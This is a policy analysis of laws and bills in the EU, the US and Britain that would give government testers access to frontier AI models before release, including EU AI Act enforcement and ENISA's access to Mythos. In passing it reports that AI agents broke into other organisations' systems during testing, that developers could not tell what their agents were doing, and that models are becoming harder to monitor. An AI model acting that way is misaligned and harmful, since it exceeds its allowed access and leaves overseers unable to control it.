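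The code also requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and could not find anyone suitable. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Act itself requires outside experts to test a very capable model. The wording of Article 55 doesn't include this requirement. The code's independent evaluators can be private firms, so a developer can comply with the code without letting any government use its model.

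### From a request for information to a fine

*Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, allow the Commission to request information, examine a model, require changes and impose fines.

Most cases will start less formally, with European Commission staff and the developer discussing the developer's practices. The Commission calls these talks "technical compliance dialogues" and describes them as the AI Office's first tool of choice. The Commission may use its formal powers when the talks are not enough, although the Act does not require it to hold talks first.

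Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, plus any other information it needs to judge compliance. It does not need to suspect a violation. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also ask the Commission to make a request if the panel needs the information for its work. Each request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

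Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do so for either of two reasons:

- the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying
- it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel

The second reason does not require an earlier request for information, so the office could go straight to an evaluation if a model looked dangerous. It could also have outside experts do the evaluation, which is useful because the office may lack staff who can test, for example, whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

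Under Article 92, the Commission can request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets testers' software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API alone may provide only black-box access. Source code is the program that trains or runs a model, not the model's weights. The article does not mention weights, chains of thought or reduced-safeguard models. The Commission could argue that "appropriate technical means" includes them all, and a developer could reply that an ordinary API is enough. The Commission must set a deadline for providing access, but the article leaves details such as how long the access must last to later rules.

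Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although these are formally "requests", a developer that ignores one can be fined. A prior evaluation is required only for requests to reduce a risk, so the Commission could arguably restrict a model without testing it first if this was "necessary and appropriate".

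A developer can also offer commitments during talks with the Commission, which can then make them binding and close the matter. This could turn a voluntary promise of access into a legal duty, which none of the published British memoranda can do.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the full amount on a developer that refuses access to a model, withholds information or ignores a measure under Article 93. It must first find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, show it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

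The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of that is €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The calculation uses turnover from the previous financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If the same company's turnover tripled to €60 billion in the current year, the maximum fine would still be €600 million, or 1% of its current turnover.

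### Whether the power reaches an unreleased model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and doesn't mention release. Whether the Office can evaluate an unreleased model therefore depends on whether the Act counts that model as a general-purpose model.

The definitions favour the developer because they leave out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), limits this exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of such work, and adds that developers must comply once they place the model on the market. The definition of a "provider", the company that owes the Commission access, also favours the developer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*, a provider of a general-purpose model is a body that develops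 one, or has one developed, and places it on the market.

There is also a reasonable case that the Act allows access before release. The duties to notify the Commission and evaluate the model begin before release, and would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model until then. Arab 48 reported that Virkkunen has said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm as well as harm that has already happened. A company may also no longer be using a model solely for research once it has finished the model and is preparing to sell it, or once its staff use it for ordinary work.

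The safer reading of the Act is that the Commission is entitled to notice and some information before a model is released, but has no clear right to use the model until the developer places it on the EU market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act can be read that way, but the claim is too confident because no article expressly grants this power.

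| What the developer owes | When it is due | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a systemic-risk model | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it | Article 52 |
| Its own evaluation | In particular before the model first goes on the market | Article 55 and recitals |
| Model report | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Code of practice |
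| Answers to the Commission's questions | By the deadline in the request | Article 91 |
| Access to the model | By the deadline in the request, but the duty is clear only once the model is on the EU market | Article 92 |

A model can be on the market before its public launch. The Act's definition covers supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. If a developer gave a model to a few European banks a month before everyone else, the Commission could argue that its right to access began then. That argument would not apply to a model that the developer offered only to American organisations or used only internally.

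Lawyers have so far disagreed mainly about incidents during testing, not about a request for access. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in the summer, the AI Office asked both companies for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, says that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach.

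The companies could use the research exclusion as an obvious defence. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could still amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion covers research before a model goes on the market, so it would be a weak defence anyway if the model was already on the EU market when it misbehaved in a test.

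Even if the Commission won this argument, it might not gain early access to models. A court could require a developer to assess the risks of an unreleased model without requiring it to let officials use the model. A dispute about access would also probably last longer than the weeks before a launch, so the developer could release the model before the dispute was resolved.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

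The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, though developers had longer to comply for models already on the market. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office was very cooperative during that year and sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler is more likely to know when the requests arrived because his firm represents model developers in dealings with the EU.

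One set of requests asked about security, independent outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other, about transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. Mondaq's account shows that the figure of 30 belongs to this second set, although some less detailed news reports connected it with safety. The Commission has not published how many companies received the safety questions. In an interview that dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests.

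Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request under other parts of the Act. Under Article 91, however, developers of general-purpose models "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if they don't. The office may therefore have chosen the title because it wanted to start gently, rather than because the companies were free to refuse.

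On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, according to Virkkunen's account in ECO. Bloomberg's sources put the contact in October, so there may have been more than one exchange. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, whether they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

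Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, but officials with access to the model could look for the behaviour themselves.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Up to then, there was no public record of a compulsory evaluation, a measure under Article 93 or a fine.

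Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the Commission's habit of starting with questions explains some of the delay. But the requests do not yet show whether a developer would hand over a model against its will, since answering a letter is much easier for a company. Several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the Commission to go further. Their open letter, as summarised by Uuk, asks EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. The signatories object that the most demanding duties still rely on what developers report about themselves, and they want the EU to build up its own ability to check those claims.

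The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could increase tensions with Washington. A demand for an unreleased American model would probably annoy the White House more than a request for documents would.

### ENISA's access to Mythos

The EU did not visibly use any of these powers in its best-known effort to obtain a particular model. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to about 40 partner organisations, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos*. These included UK AISI but not ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

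After lobbying from the EU, Anthropic proposed in late May that ENISA should have access too. The Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June but said the terms were not final. Info.sk reports that one sensitive question was what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return. The two sides kept arguing about the type and scope of ENISA's access for months, although Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* had presented it as settled. The American restrictions in June complicated the talks, and foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain even after Washington eased the restrictions.

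On 10 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA did not get access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days earlier. According to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), ENISA was by then also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had been released about a week earlier.

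The AI Act seems to compare badly with Britain's approach. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April through cooperation alone, while the EU, despite having a law, waited until September for a later version. The EU's new powers had not put it ahead of Britain when Mythos 5.1 launched, as neither ENISA nor UK AISI had the model.

But ENISA's experience is poor evidence about how well the Act works. The Commission could not enforce the relevant rules until 2 August, after most of the negotiations. Article 92 gives the right of access to the Commission and its AI Office, not to ENISA, and nobody has reported a formal request for Mythos under that article. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". The offer in May came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix software flaws, whereas an Article 92 evaluation would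 examine whether the developer was obeying the law or whether its model posed a systemic risk.

The new powers may have indirectly helped ENISA get the model. It received the model less than six weeks after they took effect, and Anthropic may have preferred to settle the matter before the Commission could formally demand access. But Washington had eased its restrictions only a month before the powers took effect, which could explain the timing just as well.

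The AI Office would put this power to a real test if it formally requested a model that the developer did not want to share. Mythos 5.1 could have been such a case. Anthropic had offered it only to American organisations, so the company could have argued that the model was not on the EU market. The Commission could have replied that Mythos 5.1 was the same model as Fable 5.1, which was presumably on sale in Europe, and that the Commission was entitled to examine that model without the extra safeguards.

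## Laws and bills in the United States and Britain

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor Britain had a law requiring developers to give government testers access to a model before releasing it. Several American states had passed laws on frontier models, and members of Congress had introduced bills. Britain's governing Labour Party had promised binding rules in 2024 but had not introduced a frontier AI bill.

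Legislators have mostly chosen weaker requirements than making developers give government testers access to their models. A law can make a developer publish its safety plans, report incidents to officials, or pay a private auditor to check whether it follows its plans. These requirements give officials documents written by the developer or its auditor. Officials who can use the model can check whether those documents are right.

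### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to Tam's legal summary *United States*, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed the bill before it became law and noted that it set no particular standard for what developers publish. The bill required a developer to explain "whether and how" it managed catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and to report an incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days. Smaller developers that trained a large enough model had to publish only a high-level report.

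This wording resembles the companies' promise at Seoul to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess their models. A developer with a thin safety plan could comply by describing it accurately. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless considers compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing a particular test into law but a weaker one against requiring access, since a law could entitle testers to use a model and let them choose the tests.

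*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed, so California chose to collect evidence first. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, while public bodies verify what the companies claim.

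California's system still relies more on trusting AI companies than on verifying what they say. According to Singer and colleagues, the state has yet to settle basic questions such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a safety framework must be, and how officials should sort serious incidents from minor ones. It also needs a stronger supply of evaluators. Until it has them, it can compare a company's documents with each other and with news reports, but it will struggle to check them against the company's models. Singer and colleagues know the subject well, but they are not all outsiders to the system they describe, because one has since joined the California emergency office and another has joined Anthropic.

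Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, began as proposals about private verifiers and auditors of AI, not government testers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, centres on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as SB 53 does. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits, starting in 2028, of whether developers meet their obligations. An auditor can catch a company that publishes a good plan and then ignores it. But because the audits are annual, a model could be on sale for months before an auditor checks how the company handled it. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

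A state that wanted to test models before release would find it difficult. It would have to hire scarce specialists, and much of the knowledge needed to test for nuclear or biological dangers is classified and belongs to the federal government. Congress is therefore better suited than the states to impose a testing requirement.

### Compulsory review by the NSA

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would give government testers more access than any other American measure described here. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests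 and release plans.

The NSA would have 30 days to check the model for abilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and it could extend the review by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

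That last provision protects companies from officials who delay a model by not finishing their tests, but an understaffed agency could lose its chance to examine a dangerous model. The longest runs on UK AISI's hardest network took days each, so even 60 days would be tight if several developers submitted models at once.

Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is right about clearances. But CAISI's budget of about $10 million suggests that the government also lacks capacity, though the NSA presumably has far more resources.

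The bill went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence. It will lapse unless it is enacted before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, less than eight weeks after the bill was introduced. A precedent is the US Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a bill from the previous Congress that would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

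### A statutory basis for CAISI

The executive branch created CAISI, and a president could close it without asking Congress. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would put the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee voted unanimously for the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

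The bill would make the testing centre's future more secure, but not its access to models. The director would set up a process for "voluntary agreements" with developers, covering classified and unclassified tests, and would have no power to regulate or enforce anything. The section would expire five years after becoming law, so the centre's future would still not be assured.

A confidentiality clause might also make what testers learn less useful. Information that a developer gives the centre could not become public without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. This would reassure a company that fears handing evidence to a regulator. But if a developer told CAISI about a serious flaw in an unreleased model, the Commerce Department might be unable to use that information to restrict the model. The clause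 covers information "shared with or provided to" the director, so it may not cover results from CAISI's own tests. A developer would probably argue that it does, since the developer provided the model.

The bill would allow the centre to work with similar bodies abroad, except those in countries the law treats as adversaries. UK AISI could therefore continue to exchange information with the centre, but that provision would not give UK AISI a right to access any model.

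Money was the main dispute in committee. The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice the centre's 2026 allocation but less than a quarter of UK AISI's regular budget. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored it, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The bill also limits the centre to 15 experts hired under special pay rules. Obernolte proposed removing that limit too, then withdrew the proposal. Even with a secure legal basis and 15 well-paid specialists, the centre would still depend heavily on other agencies.

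### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had released a much larger package in June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft that would put CAISI into law and override state regulation for three years. They later split it into separate bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which covers the most powerful models. That bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and other committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

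The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a bill that places more duties on larger companies. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same main threshold as in Biden's 2023 order.

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time it deployed the model, and report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce.
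- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also hire a private verifier licensed by the government.

The audit would check whether a company follows its framework. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, and could see unredacted records at any time. The verifier's review goes further than Illinois's law, because a company could fully follow a framework that is inadequate. The review could also reveal more than a short test of the finished model, since the verifier would learn how the company uses its models internally.

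Government testers would get none of this access. However, the commerce secretary could order the suspension of a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a fresh finding. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

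The secretary could therefore halt a model that no official had the right to examine. The evidence would have to come from the developer, the verifier, a whistleblower, or a test the developer had allowed voluntarily. This may work well after an incident, when there is something to report, but before release it depends on the verifier noticing the danger.

The FRONTIER Act would give developers some protection in return. A developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. When Commerce restricted Fable 5 in June, by contrast, it sent Anthropic a private letter that took effect at once. The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This rule might not have prevented the June letter, because Commerce could have argued that it was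 acting to control exports.

A developer that broke the verification rules would owe up to $1 million per violation per day, so refusing a verifier for 30 days would cost at most $30 million for a single violation. The EU's AI Act instead caps fines at 3% of revenue. At $1 million a day, a fine would reach that share after 150 days for a company with $5 billion in revenue and after 1,200 days for one with $40 billion. Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

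Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this kind of private verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. This request suggests that even the bill's supporters see a large gap between receiving reports and issuing an emergency order.

*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by a commentator who publishes as amuse, warns that a shortage of verifiers could have the same effect as a ban, for example if only three firms were qualified and the wait was nine months. The danger would be serious if a model needed a verifier's approval before launch. But the summary from Trahan's office describes ongoing assessment and mentions no such approval, so a busy verifier would be more likely to miss a problem than to delay a release.

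### Other proposals and their status

Senators were drafting their own legislation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) summarises Senator Mark Warner's plan, which includes a NIST-led process to test and verify models. The summary leaves open whether developers would have to take part. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, proposing a ban on releasing superintelligent AI and a pause on advanced AI development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public.

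None of this had become law by December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that no bill from the Obernolte–Trahan package had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

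The table compares the main measures, including the amendment to its cyber security bill that the British government proposed in October. A dash means that published accounts mention no such duty.

| Measure | Status | Publication | Incident reports | Private audit | Access for government testers before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | — | — |
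| New York, RAISE Act | In effect from 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes | — | — |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Passed; audits start in 2028 | Yes | Yes | Every year | — |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Every year, plus a verifier for the largest developers | — |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Approved in committee, June 2026 | — | — | — | Only by voluntary agreement |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in the House, November 2026 | — | — | — | Yes, for the NSA |
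| British cyber bill amendment | Tabled October 2026 | — | — | — | Doubtful; the stated purpose is to investigate incidents |

### The dispute over state laws

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the kind of statute the bill targets. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI.

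No state law requires government testing, so this override would not reduce testers' access, though they could lose documents. The new under secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If the state laws stopped applying before those rules were ready, developers might briefly have very few safety obligations.

At the panel Keith reported on, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said that companies need one consistent national standard and that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, answered that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia was talking about the three-year freeze in the earlier draft, but his point applies to any override that remains in force after the knowledge it was based on is out of date. Schruers's point about small businesses is less persuasive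 for frontier laws, because their heaviest duties apply to companies with very large revenues.

Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter objected to a state bill, so it does not show that the administration would reject the same duties in a federal law.

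The November 2026 elections changed the bargaining. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. Her new version would require more incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

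Democrats cannot pass a law alone, because Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans are interested, as Obernolte's and Lawler's bills show, but a compulsory NSA review would be hard to reconcile with Trump's June order, which disclaims any requirement that models be cleared before release. His administration might still accept a compulsory review in exchange for overriding state AI laws.

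### What companies and campaigners want made binding

In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Amuse cites a Washington Examiner report from the same month that the company's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act. The result would be compulsory reporting and private verification under one federal system, without compulsory government testing. OpenAI may sincerely think this is the best design, but it would also suit the company, which already publishes safety reports and works with private assessors.

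Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. They asked for binding, enforceable safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further. The FRONTIER Act meets the demand for audits. It partly meets the demand for government standards, because the under secretary would set minimum requirements but each company would write its own framework. The introduced version would override state laws, which contradicts the letter, while Trahan's rewrite comes much closer to it.

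The letter calls for more examination of models before companies deploy them, even for internal use. But the examiners need only be independent, so a licensed private firm would qualify. Gottheimer asks for more government access than either OpenAI or the coalition does. Anthropic's Amodei is closer to Gottheimer's position, since he has called for mandatory outside testing and an agency that can block a release.

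### Britain's promise of binding rules

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the pledge made sense in 2024 but rested heavily on what future models might do. He thinks Mythos, which found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, has since supplied the missing evidence.

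The pledge did not say what would be binding. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says this was hard to decide because people disagreed about which risks were most urgent, nobody knew what future systems would do or how best to test them, and developers knew more than the government. These are reasonable grounds for drafting a bill carefully, but they do less to explain why two years passed without one, particularly as a duty to give testers access would have helped the government learn what it didn't know.

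Parliament pressed the government harder after the Hugging Face break-in. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering new statutory requirements. In her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked how confident he was in developers' pre-deployment tests and requested a reply by 18 September.

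The government's update on AI policy, published three days after her letter, listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Burnham, who became prime minister in July, faced a question in the Commons about Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that he acknowledged "risks to national security".

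UK AISI did not join the calls for compulsion, and said in October that it did not seek to mandate requirements. This is weak evidence that its staff think legal powers are unnecessary, because UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill and has an obvious reason to avoid sounding like a regulator. The cyber security amendment followed on 19 October. It is the nearest the government has come to a compulsory power over AI companies, though it came in a bill on another subject. The Commons business committee proposed its new regulator in November.

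### The November letter and the G20 proposals

UK AISI's directors gave the government a much starker warning in a letter dated 29 November, published as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). As quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They added that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The directors believed that AI's capabilities could exceed people's ability to control it, but said they were highly uncertain.

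If safeguards may fail in more capable models, officials have more reason to want early access to those models. And if companies increasingly use unreleased models to build the next ones, the riskiest use may begin before a test timed for just before public release. The passages quoted in the press do not include a request for a legal right to test.

Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee on 30 November and proposed principles for an agreement among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the principles as human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how well companies manage risks, and public benefit. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, gives the last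 principle as keeping AI away from "bad actors".

Burnham offered UK AISI's expertise to help evaluate models, which suggests a role for government testers in independent assessment. But a private firm hired by the developer could also count as independent, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. A principle that allowed either would let every company that already works with private evaluators claim to comply without giving any government access to its models.

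Burnham wants leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. UK AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He acknowledged that the world could not wait a year for the summit before acting. The largest obstacle is Trump, who dismissed the need for international guardrails in September. Without American support, a compact would leave out the government with the most power over the companies Britain wants to test.

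Britain could pass a law without Trump's signature, but the news reports of Burnham's appearance on 30 November mention no bill to put Labour's 2024 promise into law. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026) reports that Burnham has acknowledged the existing approach might not always be sufficient as AI develops. That is a more open position than ministers took in 2025, when they said existing regulators were best placed to handle most AI.

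## Whether a legal duty would be more stable

British ministers have said they may impose a legal duty but have not committed to one. After the break-ins of summer 2026, Narayan said the government would consider requiring tests before deployment if existing mechanisms did not provide adequate safeguards, according to UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

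According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), Polo's institute called in July for a regulator that could require access to developers' models for testing, set conditions for release, and intervene when harms appear. Compulsory access is the mildest of these powers, and a government could adopt it without the other two.

### What a duty would add

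Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the main flaw in Trump's June order is that it doesn't compel developers to give access, because a voluntary scheme cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". A penalty for refusing access should be easier to apply than most penalties, because testers who know that a model exists will notice if they aren't allowed to use it, whereas a factory can hide its emissions.

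The Tony Blair Institute doubts that fines do much to change companies' behaviour. The effect of a fine depends on its size. If a month's delay would cost a developer £100 million, it will pay a £10 million fine and launch on time. A fine on the EU's scale could exceed the cost of the delay, which would make waiting for testing the cheaper option.

A duty would also impose the same delay on rivals. RUSI, which argues for shared standards rather than a British statute, points out that without such standards each developer negotiates separately with governments and some bear more of the burden than others. Suppose company A plans to launch on 1 March and company B on 20 March. If only A delays 30 days for testing, it launches on 31 March and loses its lead. If both must wait, B launches on 19 April and A is still 19 days ahead. But a developer outside the law's reach could release a model on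 10 March, before either of them.

Ritchie also fears that a voluntary regime, which depends on companies' goodwill, will work in good times but fail when Britain most needs it, because companies may have less reason to share their models as the models become more dangerous. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* called for statutory powers before the Seoul summit of May 2024, so the case for them does not rest only on the troubles of 2026.

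The best objection to a British law is that access would still depend on the developer's home government. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reported that warning in July, and the White House's request to developers in September supported it. A law would also depend on ministers being willing to fine companies whose investment they want. Even so, Parliament would have to vote to repeal a law, so it would be harder to end than a memorandum, which a company can abandon at short notice.

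### Objections to a duty

Developers that now give testers generous access might cut it back to whatever the law required. The Tony Blair Institute warns that rushed rules could damage the collaborative relationship between UK AISI and developers. Developers could withdraw a good deal of access. In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Whittaker notes that they gave the British and American testers "deep system access" in 2025 without any legal duty to do so.

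A law can set a minimum and let companies offer more, which they would still have reason to do because the testers' work is useful and free. Whether testers would gain overall depends on how many developers cut back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that UK AISI now gets deep access to seven of ten new models and none to the other three, and that a legal duty would give it at least basic access to all ten. If every developer cut back to the minimum, the institute would be better off only if basic access were worth more than 70% as much as deep access. If it kept deep access to four of the seven models, the threshold would fall to 50%.

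Developers may also become less candid if the tester can punish them. The Tony Blair Institute would give UK AISI a firm legal basis but not make it a regulator, which it argues would lose AISI the industry's trust. Staff from Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft contributed to the institute's paper, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it, so this advice may reflect what developers want as well as how they would behave. RUSI noted that companies are wary of the EU's AI Office, which also suggests that they may be less open with a regulator. The campaign group ControlAI nevertheless wants UK AISI to become the regulator, with the authority to enforce safety standards.

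Ritchie proposes keeping the tester and the regulator separate, with strict limits on what they tell each other. He says Britain solved a similar problem in financial services decades ago, and that companies already trust UK AISI not to pass their secrets to the competition and communications regulators. In *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman compare this arrangement to the National Cyber Security Centre, a separate source of expertise within government.

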